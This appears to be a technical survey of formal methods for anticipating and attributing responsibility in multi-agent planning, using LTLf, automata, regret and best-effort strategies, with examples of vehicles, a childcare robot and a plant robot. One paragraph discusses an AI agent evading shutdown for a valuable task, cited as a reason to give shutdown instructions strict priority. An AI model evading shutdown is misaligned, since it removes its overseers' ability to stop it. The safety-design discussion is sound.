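In some domains, optimistic or pessimistic comparison can't distinguish between an agent's plans. Grandi and colleagues call a domain *resilient* if every plan of every agent could be part of a best joint plan, which makes all of an agent's plans tie under optimistic comparison. They call it *fragile* if every plan could be part of a worst joint plan, which makes them all tie under pessimistic comparison.

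Toy-sharing can fail when Rob starts with all the toys, because Adam can grab any toy at the same moment Rob tries to hand it over, and the toy then stays where it is. Adam has then violated property, and both children still have nothing. Since this could happen under any plan, a pessimistic Rob sees no reason to respect property himself. Optimistic comparison does better here, because property is violated even in the best case if Rob takes a toy from a child.

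Grandi and colleagues' example of a resilient domain is a bin that several agents could empty. The best case is the same whether or not a given agent empties it, because another agent might. An optimistic agent therefore has no reason to empty the bin.

They suggest that anticipated blame could help where these comparisons fail. A plan makes an agent *passively* or *actively blameworthy* for a value φ if the agent anticipates passive or active responsibility for ¬φ under that plan, within a fixed horizon. Praise works the same way for values the agent satisfies.

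An agent that doesn't empty the bin is passively blameworthy, because perhaps nobody else will. If it empties the bin, it is both actively and passively praiseworthy. Rob is both actively and passively blameworthy if he takes a toy from a child. If he doesn't, he is not blameworthy with respect to property, even if Adam and Beth keep taking toys from each other.

Each plan therefore has two sets of values, those for which the agent might deserve passive blame and those for which it might deserve active blame. Grandi and colleagues don't define a full ranking of plans from these sets. The obvious ranking compares them level by level, preferring less blame for more important values. At the junction, minimising passive blame selects "Skip, Skip" under either order of priorities, because every plan risks passive blame for not crossing but only this one avoids it for collisions. Minimising active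 blame rules out "Skip, Skip", because it is the only plan that guarantees a violation. So the two criteria lead vehicle 1 to opposite choices about "Skip, Skip", much as pessimism and optimism do.

### Regret over several values

Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, show why listing everything for which an agent is responsible is a poor way to handle several values. The list doesn't show which violations the agent could have prevented together. Suppose Rob keeps his single toy while the children do nothing. He could have prevented either Adam or Beth from going without, but not both. The list still contains both violations, just as it would if he had kept two toys.

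Parker and colleagues therefore compare the actual trace with one alternative at a time. The agent is responsible for the set

X = what was true on the actual trace \ what would have been true on the alternative

where "what was true" includes the satisfied values and the negations of the violated ones. If Rob keeps the toy and the alternative is giving it to Beth, X contains the violation of Beth's subsistence value and the satisfaction of equality. The set includes what Rob's choice achieved as well as what it cost, provided the alternative would have changed it.

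To rank such sets, we subtract the number of violated values in X from the number of satisfied values at each level, then compare the results lexicographically. Keeping the toy counts against Rob if subsistence ranks first, because his score at the top level is −1, but counts in his favour if equality ranks first, because that score is then +1.

Parker and colleagues also use the set X itself as a measure of regret. Decision theorists usually define regret as a number, the gap between the utility someone got and the most they could have got given what everyone else did. With the set, an agent can explain that two options might both lead to an avoidable violation of the same value, but that one of them would at least satisfy something else, rather than report regrets of 0.8 and 0.4.

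Before acting, the agent finds the worst regret each option could bring, considering everything the others might do. This worst set is the option's *anticipated regret*. It is also the option's anticipated degree of passive responsibility, since the two definitions coincide. An option is *regret-minimising* if no other option has a better anticipated regret.

The paper applies this to fixed plans and to strategies, which can respond to events. The table shows vehicle 1's regret at the junction if neither vehicle has crossed at the start. In the last row, vehicle 1 follows a strategy of waiting for one step, then moving only if vehicle 2 is already across.

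| Vehicle 1's choice | Vehicle 2 moves at step 1 | Vehicle 2 first moves at step 2 | Vehicle 2 never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move at step 1 | collision, not crossing | none | none |
| Skip, Move | none | collision, not crossing | none |
| Skip, Skip | not crossing | not crossing | not crossing |
| Wait and see | none | not crossing | not crossing |

"Skip, Skip" and "wait and see" both minimise the worst regret, again under either order of priorities. But it would be silly to choose "Skip, Skip", because "wait and see" is at least as good whatever vehicle 2 does, and better if vehicle 2 goes first. In game-theoretic terms, "wait and see" *dominates* "Skip, Skip". So minimising the worst regret isn't enough to rule out dominated strategies.

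Parker and colleagues connect dominance to excuses. Suppose someone accuses an agent of choosing badly and names a better alternative. The agent has an excuse if the others could have acted in a way that made its choice strictly better than that alternative. An agent bears *inexcusable* passive responsibility when it is passively responsible and has no such excuse.

The paper has three main results:

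- A strategy minimises anticipated passive responsibility exactly when it is regret-minimising.
- A strategy minimises anticipated inexcusable responsibility exactly when no other strategy dominates it.
- There is always at least one strategy that does both.

For the last result, we start with any regret-minimising strategy. If another strategy dominates it, the dominating strategy does at least as well in every case, so its worst regret can't be greater. We move to the dominating strategy and repeat. The horizon is finite, so there are finitely many distinct strategies and the process has to end.

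It can be surprisingly easy to have an excuse, even for a collision. If vehicle 1 drives straight in and collides, it can answer any accusation by saying that vehicle 2 might have waited. In that case, driving straight in would have been at least as good as "Skip, Move" and better than the cautious options. It can also answer the accusation that it should have chosen "Skip, Move" by pointing to the case where vehicle 2 first moves at step 2. If vehicle 1 always skips and vehicle 2 crosses first, however, vehicle 1 has no excuse for failing to follow.

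Parker and colleagues consider a stricter rule, under which the excuse must involve a margin at least as large as the one in the accusation. This rule can lead to cycles. In their example, strategy A can beat strategy B by three values, but B can beat A by at most two. The same holds between B and a third strategy, C, and between C and A. The rule then implies that A is preferable to B, B to C and C to A, so they keep the weaker rule.

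They recommend minimising both kinds of responsibility, but have reservations about regret because a strategy with a slightly worse worst case might still do much better "overall". Their model has no probabilities, so they can't define "overall" in it. For some applications they would require only that no other strategy dominates the one chosen. This weaker requirement permits driving straight in at the junction.

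### An experiment with random games

Parker's *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection*, a paper for the 2023 workshop on multi-objective decision making (MODeM), tests some of these ideas in simulation. Each game lasts one step and has two agents with four actions each. For each of the 16 pairs of actions, the program randomly selects which of four values are satisfied. It generates 100,000 such games for each pairing of agent types.

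The values have numerical weights instead of strict priorities. In the first experiment, both agents weight them 40, 10, 0 and −50, so both want to avoid the last outcome. In the second, one agent swaps the 10 and the 0, so they disagree slightly. In the third, the weights are 10, 40, 0 and −50 for one agent and 10, 0, 40 and −50 for the other, so each cares most about something to which the other is indifferent.

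Parker compared optimistic, pessimistic and random agents with two kinds of agent that minimise regret. The simple version of regret adds up each thing the agent could have changed, even if no single alternative would have changed them all, which is the mistake of blaming Rob for both children. *Consistent* regret counts only what a single alternative could have changed.

The table shows the first agent's average scores. The best possible outcome scores 50, and two random agents average about 0.

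| Agent type | Same type, shared weights | Same type, slight disagreement | Same type, strong disagreement | Random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 33.2 | 24.0 | 19.0 | 8.9 to 9.1 |
| Pessimistic | 14.6 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 12.3 to 12.4 |
| Simple regret | 19.5 | 19.6 | 19.0 | 13.1 to 13.3 |
| Consistent regret | 21.9 | 21.5 | 20.3 | 13.6 to 13.7 |

Optimists do very well together when they share weights. If one pair of actions is clearly the best, both agents aim for it and get it without communicating. With shared weights, the optimist scored highest with every partner except the random one. When the agents disagreed slightly, the only other exception was an optimistic partner, with whom a consistent-regret agent scored 26.4 and a second optimist 24.0. A random partner usually doesn't take the action needed for the best outcome, and with that partner the optimist came last of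 the four.

Consistent regret did best with random partners and, with one exception, when the agents disagreed strongly. In that exception, an optimist paired with a consistent-regret agent scored 21.0, compared with 20.3 for two consistent-regret agents. Parker says this deserves investigation.

He also ran a central planner that chooses both agents' actions to maximise the worse-off agent's score. It averaged 48.5, 47.3 and 44.4 in the three experiments. Even the two optimists with shared weights scored about 15 points lower, so being able to coordinate raised scores more than any choice among these methods.

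Parker calls the experiment "quite preliminary". It uses random tables, which are unlike real domains, and it has only a single step, so it can't test temporal goals. Average scores are also an unfair test for pessimists, who aim to avoid bad results rather than do well on average. And since the values have weights, we can learn little from the results about strict priorities.

The same paper describes a case where minimising regret picks the wrong plan. Suppose one plan satisfies ω₁ and ω₂, another satisfies ω₁ and ω₃, and satisfying ω₁ reverses which of the other two matters more. Regret leaves out ω₁ because both plans satisfy it, so the comparison uses the wrong ranking of ω₂ and ω₃. This can't happen with weights or with the counting order, where removing what two plans have in common never changes which is better.

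### The case against strict priority

With strict priority, the smallest gain at a higher level outweighs any loss at lower levels. Suppose the hospital robot has μ = 3 and is carrying blood to a patient who is bleeding badly, and somebody is standing in the corridor. The robot asks them to move and waits, because the horn would annoy them and no delay can outweigh that annoyance.

Moral philosophers know the problem from *leximin*, which ranks outcomes first by the welfare of the worst-off person. According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), such a rule often ranks tiny benefits for worse-off people above enormous benefits for people only slightly better off.

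Grandi and colleagues chose strict priority to guarantee that lesser values such as politeness, however many there are, could never override an important one such as safety. However, weights can guarantee this too if the list of values is fixed and the outcomes are known. In the toy example, we can give each subsistence value a weight of 4, property 2 and equality 1. Each weight is greater than the sum of the weights at lower levels, so adding them up ranks traces exactly as the counting order does. The advantage of a value base is that adding another rule about politeness doesn't require recalculating weights.

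The difference becomes much larger when probabilities are involved. Ordinary expected utility theory assumes *continuity*, which roughly means that a small enough chance of something terrible can be worth taking for a sure improvement. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) discusses a theorem, proved by Melvin Hausner in 1954, about what happens if we drop continuity and keep the other assumptions. Options still have expected utilities, but these are lists of numbers that we compare lexicographically, and no single number can replace them.

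If avoiding collisions comes first on such a list, staying parked ranks above driving with a one-in-a-billion chance of crashing, whatever the journey is for. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) makes the related point that, at least in the simplest cases, moral theories with absolute prohibitions have the same structure under risk as gambles with infinite payoffs. With the weights 4, 2 and 1, by contrast, Rob would accept a small enough risk to subsistence for the sake of equality.

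One reply is that some requirements should never be traded for anything else. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, defend this for shutdown instructions. If evading shutdown carries only a finite penalty, a valuable enough task could make evasion worthwhile, so they give the instruction strict priority over every task. This reply is convincing for shutdown because an agent can usually obey the instruction and is free to work the rest of the time. It is less convincing for collisions, since every journey carries some risk of one and avoiding them would therefore settle every decision.

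Another reply is to write the higher value as a threshold. Subsistence already works this way. Once both children have a toy, further toys do not improve subsistence, so the lower values determine the ranking. Grandi and colleagues list it as a limitation that LTLf formulas are either true or false, but it helps here. The problem is worse when a planner measures violations by degree, because a small improvement in the highest value is nearly always possible. Strict priority is still used for robots, for example in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

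But somebody has to set the threshold. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) calls such a setting an "ethical hyper-parameter", because it determines what counts as fulfilling a duty. A threshold also makes the robot's behaviour change abruptly at the cutoff. If the hospital makes "the blood arrives within ten minutes" a top-level value, the robot will wait quietly for nine minutes, but it will sound the horn outside the operating theatre if the blood would otherwise arrive one second late, unless safety is on a higher level still.

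## Computing the answers: automata, planners and cost

So far, a table of 16 joint plans has been enough to answer every question about the junction, but tables quickly become impractical as plans get longer. With two actions and 100 steps, a single vehicle has 2¹⁰⁰ plans, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A program therefore has to check formulas, find plans and search for the alternatives that determine responsibility without listing every case.

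### From a formula to an automaton

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a finite set of states. It starts in one of them and reads a trace one time point at a time. Its next state depends only on its current state and on what is true at that time point, including the actions. It accepts the trace if it is in an *accepting* state, one of a designated subset, when the trace ends. For every LTLf formula, there is an automaton that accepts exactly the traces on which the formula is true.

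The automaton for G¬collision only has to record whether a collision has occurred, and the one for G(request → F response) whether a request is still unanswered. Each needs two states.

| Formula | Automaton state | Accepting? | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| G¬collision | clear (start) | yes | crashed if there is a collision, otherwise clear |
| G¬collision | crashed | no | crashed, whatever happens |
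| G(request → F response) | idle (start) | yes | pending if there is a request and no response, otherwise idle |
| G(request → F response) | pending | no | idle if there is a response, otherwise pending |

Suppose the hospital robot receives requests at times 0 and 2 and responds at time 3. The second automaton is in "pending" after times 0, 1 and 2, and returns to "idle" after time 3. It accepts the trace if the trace ends there, but rejects it if another request arrives at time 4 and the trace ends then without a response.

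### Rewriting the formula along the way

*Formula progression* checks a trace against a formula without first building an automaton. After each time point, the program replaces the formula with one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. Bacchus and Kabanza used this method in their planner TLPlan.

The method relies on the earlier equivalences that split each operator into a part about the present and a part about the next time point. Let A stand for G(request → F response). It is equivalent to (request → F response) ∧ NA, so there are two cases at each time point:

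- If there is no request, or there is a response, the first part is already true and only A remains.
- If there is a request and no response, the rest of the trace has to satisfy F response ∧ A.

When the formula is F response ∧ A, a response changes it back to A, and anything else leaves it unchanged. These are the only two formulas that occur, and they are the automaton's two states, "idle" (A) and "pending" (F response ∧ A).

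When the trace ends, an outstanding F counts as false and an outstanding G as true. This rule isn't quite enough for strict "next", because XG¬collision also requires another time point to exist. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) therefore checks the last time point separately, by testing whether that time point, taken as a trace by itself, satisfies the current formula.

Progression produces only the formulas that the actual trace leads to, which can save a lot of work. However, simple rewriting may not reduce an unsatisfiable remaining formula to ⊥. For example, F ticket ∧ G¬ticket is false on every trace, but each half is true on some traces, so a program needs a separate satisfiability check to detect the contradiction.

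### How large the automaton gets

The automata above are *deterministic*, meaning they always have exactly one next state. A *nondeterministic* automaton can have several possible next states, and it accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state.

In the worst case, the nondeterministic automaton is exponentially larger than the formula and the deterministic one is doubly exponentially larger, as *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) notes. In *A Tableau Construction for Finite Linear-Time Temporal Logic* (2019), each state of the nondeterministic automaton is a set of formulas that the rest of the trace has to satisfy, and a formula of length n needs at most 2ⁿ states. Each state of the deterministic automaton is the set of states the nondeterministic one could currently be in, so there can be up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ of them.

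A deterministic automaton can need far more states than a nondeterministic one. Suppose the formula requires a traffic light to be red exactly ten time points before the last one. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which red light is the right one and then count ten more time points, which takes 12 states. A deterministic automaton cannot guess, so it has to record which of the latest 11 time points were red, which takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 states.

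In practice, the automata are often much smaller than the bounds. G(request → F response) has five symbols, so the doubly exponential bound is 2³², or over four billion states, but two states are enough. *DeepDFA* (2026) describes the deterministic automata as often quite small. When they are large, a program can generate their states only as it needs them. Aminof and colleagues point out that storing one state of the deterministic automaton takes only one bit for each state of the nondeterministic one.

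### Four verdicts during execution

While a plan is still running, it matters whether the current verdict can change. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, distinguish four cases, which we can call *met for good*, *broken for good*, *met so far* and *unmet so far*.

A program can label each state of the deterministic automaton in advance with one of four verdicts. An accepting state is labelled "met for good" if every state reachable from it is also accepting, and "met so far" otherwise. A rejecting state is labelled "broken for good" if no accepting state is reachable from it, and "unmet so far" otherwise.

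| Situation at the junction | G¬collision | F crossed1 | (¬crossed1) W crossed2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has crossed | met so far | unmet so far | met so far |
| Vehicle 2 has crossed first | met so far | unmet so far | met for good |
| Vehicle 1 has crossed first | met so far | met for good | broken for good |
| The vehicles have collided | broken for good | unmet so far | met so far |

De Giacomo and colleagues describe labelling the states before making the automaton deterministic, but this can give wrong verdicts. In the 12-state automaton for the red light, the last state is accepting and has no outgoing transitions. Their labelling rule would mark it "met for good", although one more time point can make the formula false.

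Several formulas can become impossible to satisfy together while each can still be satisfied alone. In an example from De Giacomo and colleagues, a customer who pays for a registration must eventually get a ticket, and no customer may both get a ticket and cancel. Suppose a customer pays and then cancels. The first rule is not yet met, and the second is currently met. But the customer can no longer satisfy both, because the first now requires a ticket and the second forbids one. An automaton for the conjunction detects this immediately, while separate automata would detect no violation until a rule was broken or the trace ended.

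The four verdicts can also appear inside new rules. For example, a duty to apologise after breaking a promise is a *compensation* rule, which applies only once another rule is permanently broken. De Giacomo and colleagues write such rules in LDLf, a more expressive logic that adds regular expressions to LTLf. Checking whether an LDLf formula is satisfiable is no harder in the worst case than for LTLf.

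### When a violation is final enough

A violation is final if the execution has ended or if no continuation could repair it. A violation of G(request → F response) can become final only when the execution ends, because each of the formula's two automaton states is reachable from the other. A response could still arrive no matter how long a request has been waiting.

The automaton also allows continuations that the action theory rules out, which is why F crossed1 is only "unmet so far" after a collision. Similarly, a collision is impossible once either vehicle is across, but G¬collision is still only "met so far". To get the right verdicts for this domain, we have to consider only the continuations that the action theory allows.

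Responsibility can remain unsettled even after a value has been permanently violated. Suppose Rob, the childcare robot, drops a vase at the first step, and Adam's plan may or may not include knocking it over at the second. Rob's action permanently violates the value G¬broken. He is already actively responsible, assuming that the vase could have survived if everyone had left it alone. But whether he is passively responsible depends on what Adam does next. If Adam performs the knocking action, even though the vase is already broken, then it would have broken without Rob's action too, and Rob could not have prevented the violation. Judging passive responsibility may therefore require waiting until the other agents have finished their plans.

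### Searching the domain and the automaton together

A planner can use an automaton to search for a plan that satisfies a temporal goal. It searches over pairs of a world state and an automaton state. This search space is called the *product*.

Suppose a central planner wants vehicle 1 to cross safely after vehicle 2:

((¬crossed1) U crossed2) ∧ F crossed1 ∧ G¬collision

The automaton needs four states: "waiting", "halfway" (vehicle 2 is across), "done" and "failed". From the empty world state, the search goes as follows:

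1. The planner starts with the pair (∅, waiting).
2. If both vehicles skip, nothing changes. If vehicle 1 moves, alone or together with vehicle 2, the automaton goes to "failed". This state is broken for good, so the planner abandons those branches.
3. If only vehicle 2 moves, the new pair is ({crossed2}, halfway).
4. From there, vehicle 1 moves, and the new pair is ({crossed1, crossed2}, done). The automaton state is accepting, so the planner has found a plan.

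If vehicle 1 crosses first, the vehicles reach the same world state, {crossed1, crossed2}, but paired with "failed". The product therefore distinguishes the two routes.

A domain with 30 propositions has over a billion world states, so planners usually generate only the pairs of world state and automaton state that they visit. A planner that controls every agent can use the smaller nondeterministic automaton, because it needs to find only one accepting run.

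### What PDDL3 can express

Parker and colleagues outline how to answer questions about responsibility with planners that take PDDL input. The temporal constraints in PDDL3 don't allow one temporal operator inside another.

Even with this restriction, PDDL3 has *always* and *sometime* for G and F, and an ordinary goal can express FG. It also has a built-in constraint, *sometime-after*, for the response form G(φ → Fψ), so the user doesn't have to nest operators. But a longer sequence, such as "pick up the parcel, then deliver it, then return", is written F(pickup ∧ XF(deliver ∧ XF return)) in LTL, and formulas like this generally have no direct equivalent in PDDL3. Still, Parker and colleagues expect PDDL3 to be sufficient for the vast majority of realistic outcomes.

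For the rest, a program can build the automaton into the domain description. It adds propositions for the automaton's state, such as *pending*, and rules that update them at every step. The temporal goal then becomes an ordinary goal about the final state, but a very large automaton can make the domain description very large too.

### Finding out what an agent could have done

Passive responsibility requires that the outcome occurred and that the agent could have prevented it while the others kept their plans. Parker and colleagues turn these two conditions into two planning problems. They add a predicate do(i, a, t), which is true if agent i performs action a at time t, so that the goal can fix an agent's actions.

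If both vehicles followed "Move, Move" and collided, the test for vehicle 1 has two steps:

1. Fix all four actions and set the goal F collision. The planner finds a plan, so the outcome did occur.
2. Fix only vehicle 2's two actions and set the goal G¬collision. The planner can return "Skip, Move" for vehicle 1, so vehicle 1 is passively responsible.

The second problem should also fix the length of the plan. Otherwise, an agent accused of failing to cross might count as able to cross just because the planner used a longer plan.

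Checking active responsibility also requires solving two planning problems. The first is to find any joint plan that avoids the outcome. The second is to find one that avoids it while keeping the agent's own plan fixed. The agent is actively responsible if the first problem has a solution and the second has none. Showing that the second has none can be hard in practice, because many planners are much better at finding plans than at proving that none exist. For contributive responsibility, the program may have to try every group that includes the agent, and with ten agents there are 512 such groups.

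Anticipating passive responsibility is more complicated, because the other agents' plans are unknown. The planner has to find plans for the other agents under which the agent's intended plan leads to the outcome but a different plan for the agent would avoid it. Parker and colleagues run two copies of the domain side by side, both starting in the same state, and require the other agents to perform the same actions in both. The table shows the construction for vehicle 1 and the plan "Move, Skip", when neither vehicle has crossed.

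| | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | Move, Skip (the plan being tested) | Skip, Move (found by the planner) |
| Vehicle 2 | Move, Move (found by the planner) | Move, Move (must match the first copy) |
| Goal | F collision | G¬collision |
| What happens | collision at step 1 | 2 crosses, then 1 |

The planner finds a solution that satisfies both goals at once, so vehicle 1 anticipates passive responsibility for a collision. The planner has to repeat the search for each starting state the agent considers possible, and one success is enough for the agent to anticipate responsibility. If vehicle 2 has already crossed, there is no solution, because no plan leads to a collision.

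The same test covers contributive responsibility without a search through groups, since anticipating one kind of responsibility is equivalent to anticipating the other. Parker and colleagues leave a full implementation to future work, so their paper doesn't show how fast any of this would run.

### How hard the questions are

Computer scientists classify yes-or-no problems by the resources needed to solve them. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. The hardest problems in NP are *NP-complete*, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them. An *NP oracle*, an imaginary subroutine that answers any NP question in one step, helps describe problems that may be harder still.

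Parker and colleagues obtain these results for fixed plans:

| Kind of responsibility | Attribution | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Contributive | at most: guess a group, then consult an NP oracle (Σ₂ᵖ) | NP-complete |
| Active | at most: polynomial time with two questions to an NP oracle | at most: polynomial time with an NP oracle (Δ₂ᵖ) |
| Agentive active | at most: polynomial time with an NP oracle (Δ₂ᵖ) | at most: polynomial time with an NP oracle (Δ₂ᵖ) |

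Attributing passive responsibility is in NP because the alternative plan is short, and a program can run it and check the outcome in polynomial time. The entries marked "at most" are upper bounds, so the table suggests but doesn't prove that contributive responsibility is harder to attribute than to anticipate.

An agent choosing a plan usually wants to know whether it has one under which it does *not* anticipate passive responsibility. Parker and colleagues don't classify this problem, but it is in Σ₂ᵖ, the same class as contributive attribution, because one can guess a plan and check it with an NP oracle.

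Grandi and colleagues find a higher complexity for their version of anticipated blame, which is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Optimistic and pessimistic comparison of individual plans are also PSPACE-complete, as is testing whether any joint plan within the horizon is better than a given one. Comparing two given joint plans takes only polynomial time.

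The two papers' complexity results differ largely because they specify the horizon differently. In the attribution and anticipation problems of Parker and colleagues, the input includes a whole plan, and any alternative has the same length. Grandi and colleagues give the horizon as a number. A horizon of one million takes only 20 binary digits, but a plan of that length has a million steps, which is too long to serve as a short proof. Designers who care only about plans short enough to write out step by step can therefore expect the lower complexity for anticipated blame.

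### Why passive attribution is NP-hard

To show that a problem is NP-hard, it is enough to translate a known NP-complete problem into it. Parker and colleagues use *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables p₁, …, pₙ of a propositional formula ψ makes ψ true.

Their printed proof needs two corrections. It uses the outcome ψ ∧ G¬p₀, where p₀ is an extra proposition that the executed plan makes true. This outcome never occurs on the executed trace, so the agent can't be responsible for it. Also, without a temporal operator in front of it, ψ concerns only time 0, before the agent has done anything. We can fix both problems by using the outcome

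ω = ¬(FGψ ∧ G¬p₀)

There is one agent, and every proposition starts false. For each variable pⱼ, the agent has an action that makes pⱼ true. It can also Skip, or perform Fail, which makes p₀ true. No action makes a proposition false. The executed plan is Fail repeated n times.

The agent is passively responsible for ω exactly when ψ is satisfiable:

- **The outcome occurred.** After the first Fail, p₀ is true. This makes G¬p₀ false and ω true.
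- **If ψ is satisfiable, the agent could have prevented ω.** It could have made the required variables true, one per step, and then skipped for any remaining steps. There are at most n such variables, so the plan is long enough. In the last state ψ is true, so FGψ is true, and p₀ is never true. Hence ω is false.
- **If the agent could have prevented ω, then ψ is satisfiable.** Some alternative plan makes FGψ true. On a finite trace, as Artale and colleagues also note, this means that ψ is true in the last state. That state therefore gives an assignment that satisfies ψ.

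For example, if ψ is (p₁ ∨ p₂) ∧ ¬p₁, the agent could have made p₂ true and then skipped. If ψ is p₁ ∧ ¬p₁, no plan could have made ψ true, so the agent isn't responsible.

The extra proposition p₀ makes sure that ω occurs on the executed trace. Without it, Fail would change nothing, and a ψ that is true when all variables are false would already be satisfied. The agent would then not be responsible, even though ψ is satisfiable.

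The translation takes polynomial time, so passive attribution is NP-hard. The proof needs only one agent and one possible starting state. In that case anticipation is the same problem as attribution, so anticipation is NP-hard too. Even with a single agent, the number of things it could have done makes the problem hard.

### Checking plans written by language models

Language models often write plans in ordinary English, which a program has to translate before it can check them. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had a language model turn each plan and its goal into a formal description and an LTL formula. A *model checker*, a program that tests a formula against every possible run of a system, then checked whether the plan was valid. They compared this method with asking the language model directly.

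| Model and method | Accuracy | No usable translation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, model checker | 52.1% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 80.4% | – |
| GPT-5, model checker | 95.9% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 99.6% | – |

The formal check made the results worse for both models. The model checker's accuracy figures also leave out the plans without a usable translation. If we count those as errors, GPT-5's accuracy falls to about 89%.

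Ramani and colleagues argue that formal verification is still valuable because a direct answer comes with no guarantee. But verification's guarantee covers only the translated plan, and they found cases where GPT-5's translation passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. The goal formulas may also be too weak, because they have the form F goal, which is true of a plan that reaches the goal and then undoes it. The test used simple planning problems and older models, with GPT-5 set to low reasoning effort, so newer models may translate better.

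*VeriPlan* (2025) relies less on free translation. A language model sorts the user's rules into categories with ready-made LTL templates, and the user checks the result in English before the model checker runs.

Another approach enforces the formula while the model acts. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes Agent-C, a system that checks temporal rules as the model writes each call to an outside tool and steers the model towards calls that comply. The share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though these figures measure only compliance with the formal rules. GPT-5 also did slightly better at its tasks, rising from 66.1% to 70.6%, because the system finds a permitted alternative instead of only blocking a forbidden call.

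## Responsibility of an agent that reacts to events

So far, passive responsibility has depended on what would have happened if the other agents had kept to their plans, but drivers react to each other. Suppose neither vehicle has crossed the junction and both wait for one step. Vehicle 1 then moves while vehicle 2 stays put, so vehicle 2 never gets across. If vehicle 2's plan was "Skip, Skip", vehicle 1 could not have changed this. But if vehicle 2 was following a rule to wait for one step and then move only if vehicle 1 was already across, vehicle 1 could have got both across by moving at once.

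The trace is the same in both cases. To judge whether vehicle 1 could have prevented the outcome, we need to know what vehicle 2 would have done in a situation that never arose. A fixed plan does not specify this, so *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* defines active and passive responsibility for strategies instead of plans.

### Strategies and environment specifications

A *strategy* is a rule that chooses each action based on what has happened so far. The model has a single agent, and everything else, including other people and vehicles, belongs to the *environment*. At each time point the agent chooses first, and the environment responds after seeing that choice. The agent can also decide to stop, which ends the trace. An agent strategy σ and an environment strategy τ together produce exactly one trace.

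The paper's example is a robot that looks after a plant. Each morning and evening, the robot decides whether to water the plant, and then it either rains or doesn't. The atom *water* belongs to the robot and *rain* to the environment. A day has two time points, 0 and 1, with no extra final state, because the atoms record events.

A robot that always runs for both half-days has eight strategies, since it makes one choice for the morning and one for the evening after each kind of morning. The weather has 64 strategies because it can respond differently to everything the robot might have done, and only four of these do not depend on what the robot does.

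An *environment specification* E is an LTLf formula that the environment is assumed to respect. We consider only the environment strategies that *enforce* E, that is, keep it true whatever the agent does. The agent may stop at any time, so E has to be true wherever the trace could end. "It rains at least once today" therefore can't be written as F rain, which would require rain in the morning. The formula X⊤ → F rain works because it requires rain only if the trace includes a second half-day.

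Restricting the environment to strategies that enforce E avoids a problem that arises when the environment is unrestricted and the agent's goal is E → φ. *Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) illustrates the problem with the droid C-3PO, who has to load boxes onto a ship. Under the port's rules, a droid that stops loading while boxes are waiting is dismantled. C-3PO can't guarantee his survival, but he should keep loading. With the goal E → φ, however, loading nothing at the first step can count as doing his best, because the port might break its own rules if he is idle, which would make E false and the implication true.

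### Winning, dominant and best-effort strategies

For a goal φ and an environment specification E:

- A strategy is *winning* if it satisfies φ against every environment strategy that enforces E.
- One strategy *dominates* another if it satisfies φ against every such environment strategy that the other does. It *strictly* dominates the other if it also succeeds against at least one more.
- A strategy is *dominant* if it dominates every other strategy.
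- A strategy is *best-effort* if no other strategy strictly dominates it.

Every winning strategy is dominant, and every dominant strategy is best-effort. Conversely, if a winning strategy exists, every best-effort strategy is winning, because otherwise the winning strategy would strictly dominate it. Similarly, if a dominant strategy D exists, every best-effort strategy σ is dominant. D dominates σ, but not strictly, because σ is best-effort, so σ also dominates D. Therefore σ succeeds wherever D does, which is wherever any strategy can.

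### Giving the plant water exactly once

Suppose the plant should get water exactly once during the day, either from the robot or from the rain. We count the two separately, so rain and watering in the same half-day make two. With the abbreviations

none = ¬water ∧ ¬rain

one = (water ∧ ¬rain) ∨ (¬water ∧ rain)

the value is

φ = X last ∧ (none U (one ∧ NG none))

The second part means that there is no water until some half-day with exactly one source, and none afterwards. The first part fixes the day at two half-days, since *last* is true only at the last time point. Without it, a robot could do nothing in the morning and, if it rained, stop at midday before evening rain could spoil the result.

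The table shows how many times the plant gets water under five of the robot's strategies, if the robot's actions don't affect the weather. "Wait and see" means leaving the plant alone in the morning and watering it in the evening only if the morning was dry. The timer waters the plant every evening.

| Robot's strategy | No rain | Rain in the morning | Rain in the evening | Rain both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
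| Never water | 0 | **1** | **1** | 2 |
| Morning only | **1** | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wait and see | **1** | **1** | 2 | 2 |
| Timer | **1** | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Water both times | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

"Wait and see" strictly dominates the timer. The two strategies differ only after a rainy morning, when the timer waters the plant a second time and is certain to fail. The strategy of watering both times never succeeds, so every strategy that sometimes succeeds strictly dominates it.

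"Never water" and "wait and see" are both best-effort. The first succeeds when it rains only in the evening, and the second when it doesn't rain at all. The robot cannot tell these cases apart until after its last choice, so no strategy can succeed in both, and therefore no strategy is dominant.

It is more surprising that "morning only" is best-effort, since "wait and see" does at least as well in every column of the table. But the table leaves out weather that reacts to the robot. Suppose the morning is always dry, and it rains in the evening exactly when the robot did not water in the morning. "Morning only" succeeds against this weather, while "wait and see" fails because it adds its own water to the rain. Such weather is unrealistic, but an environment specification that constrains single traces cannot exclude it while allowing all ordinary weather, because weather that ignores the robot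 could have produced each of the same traces.

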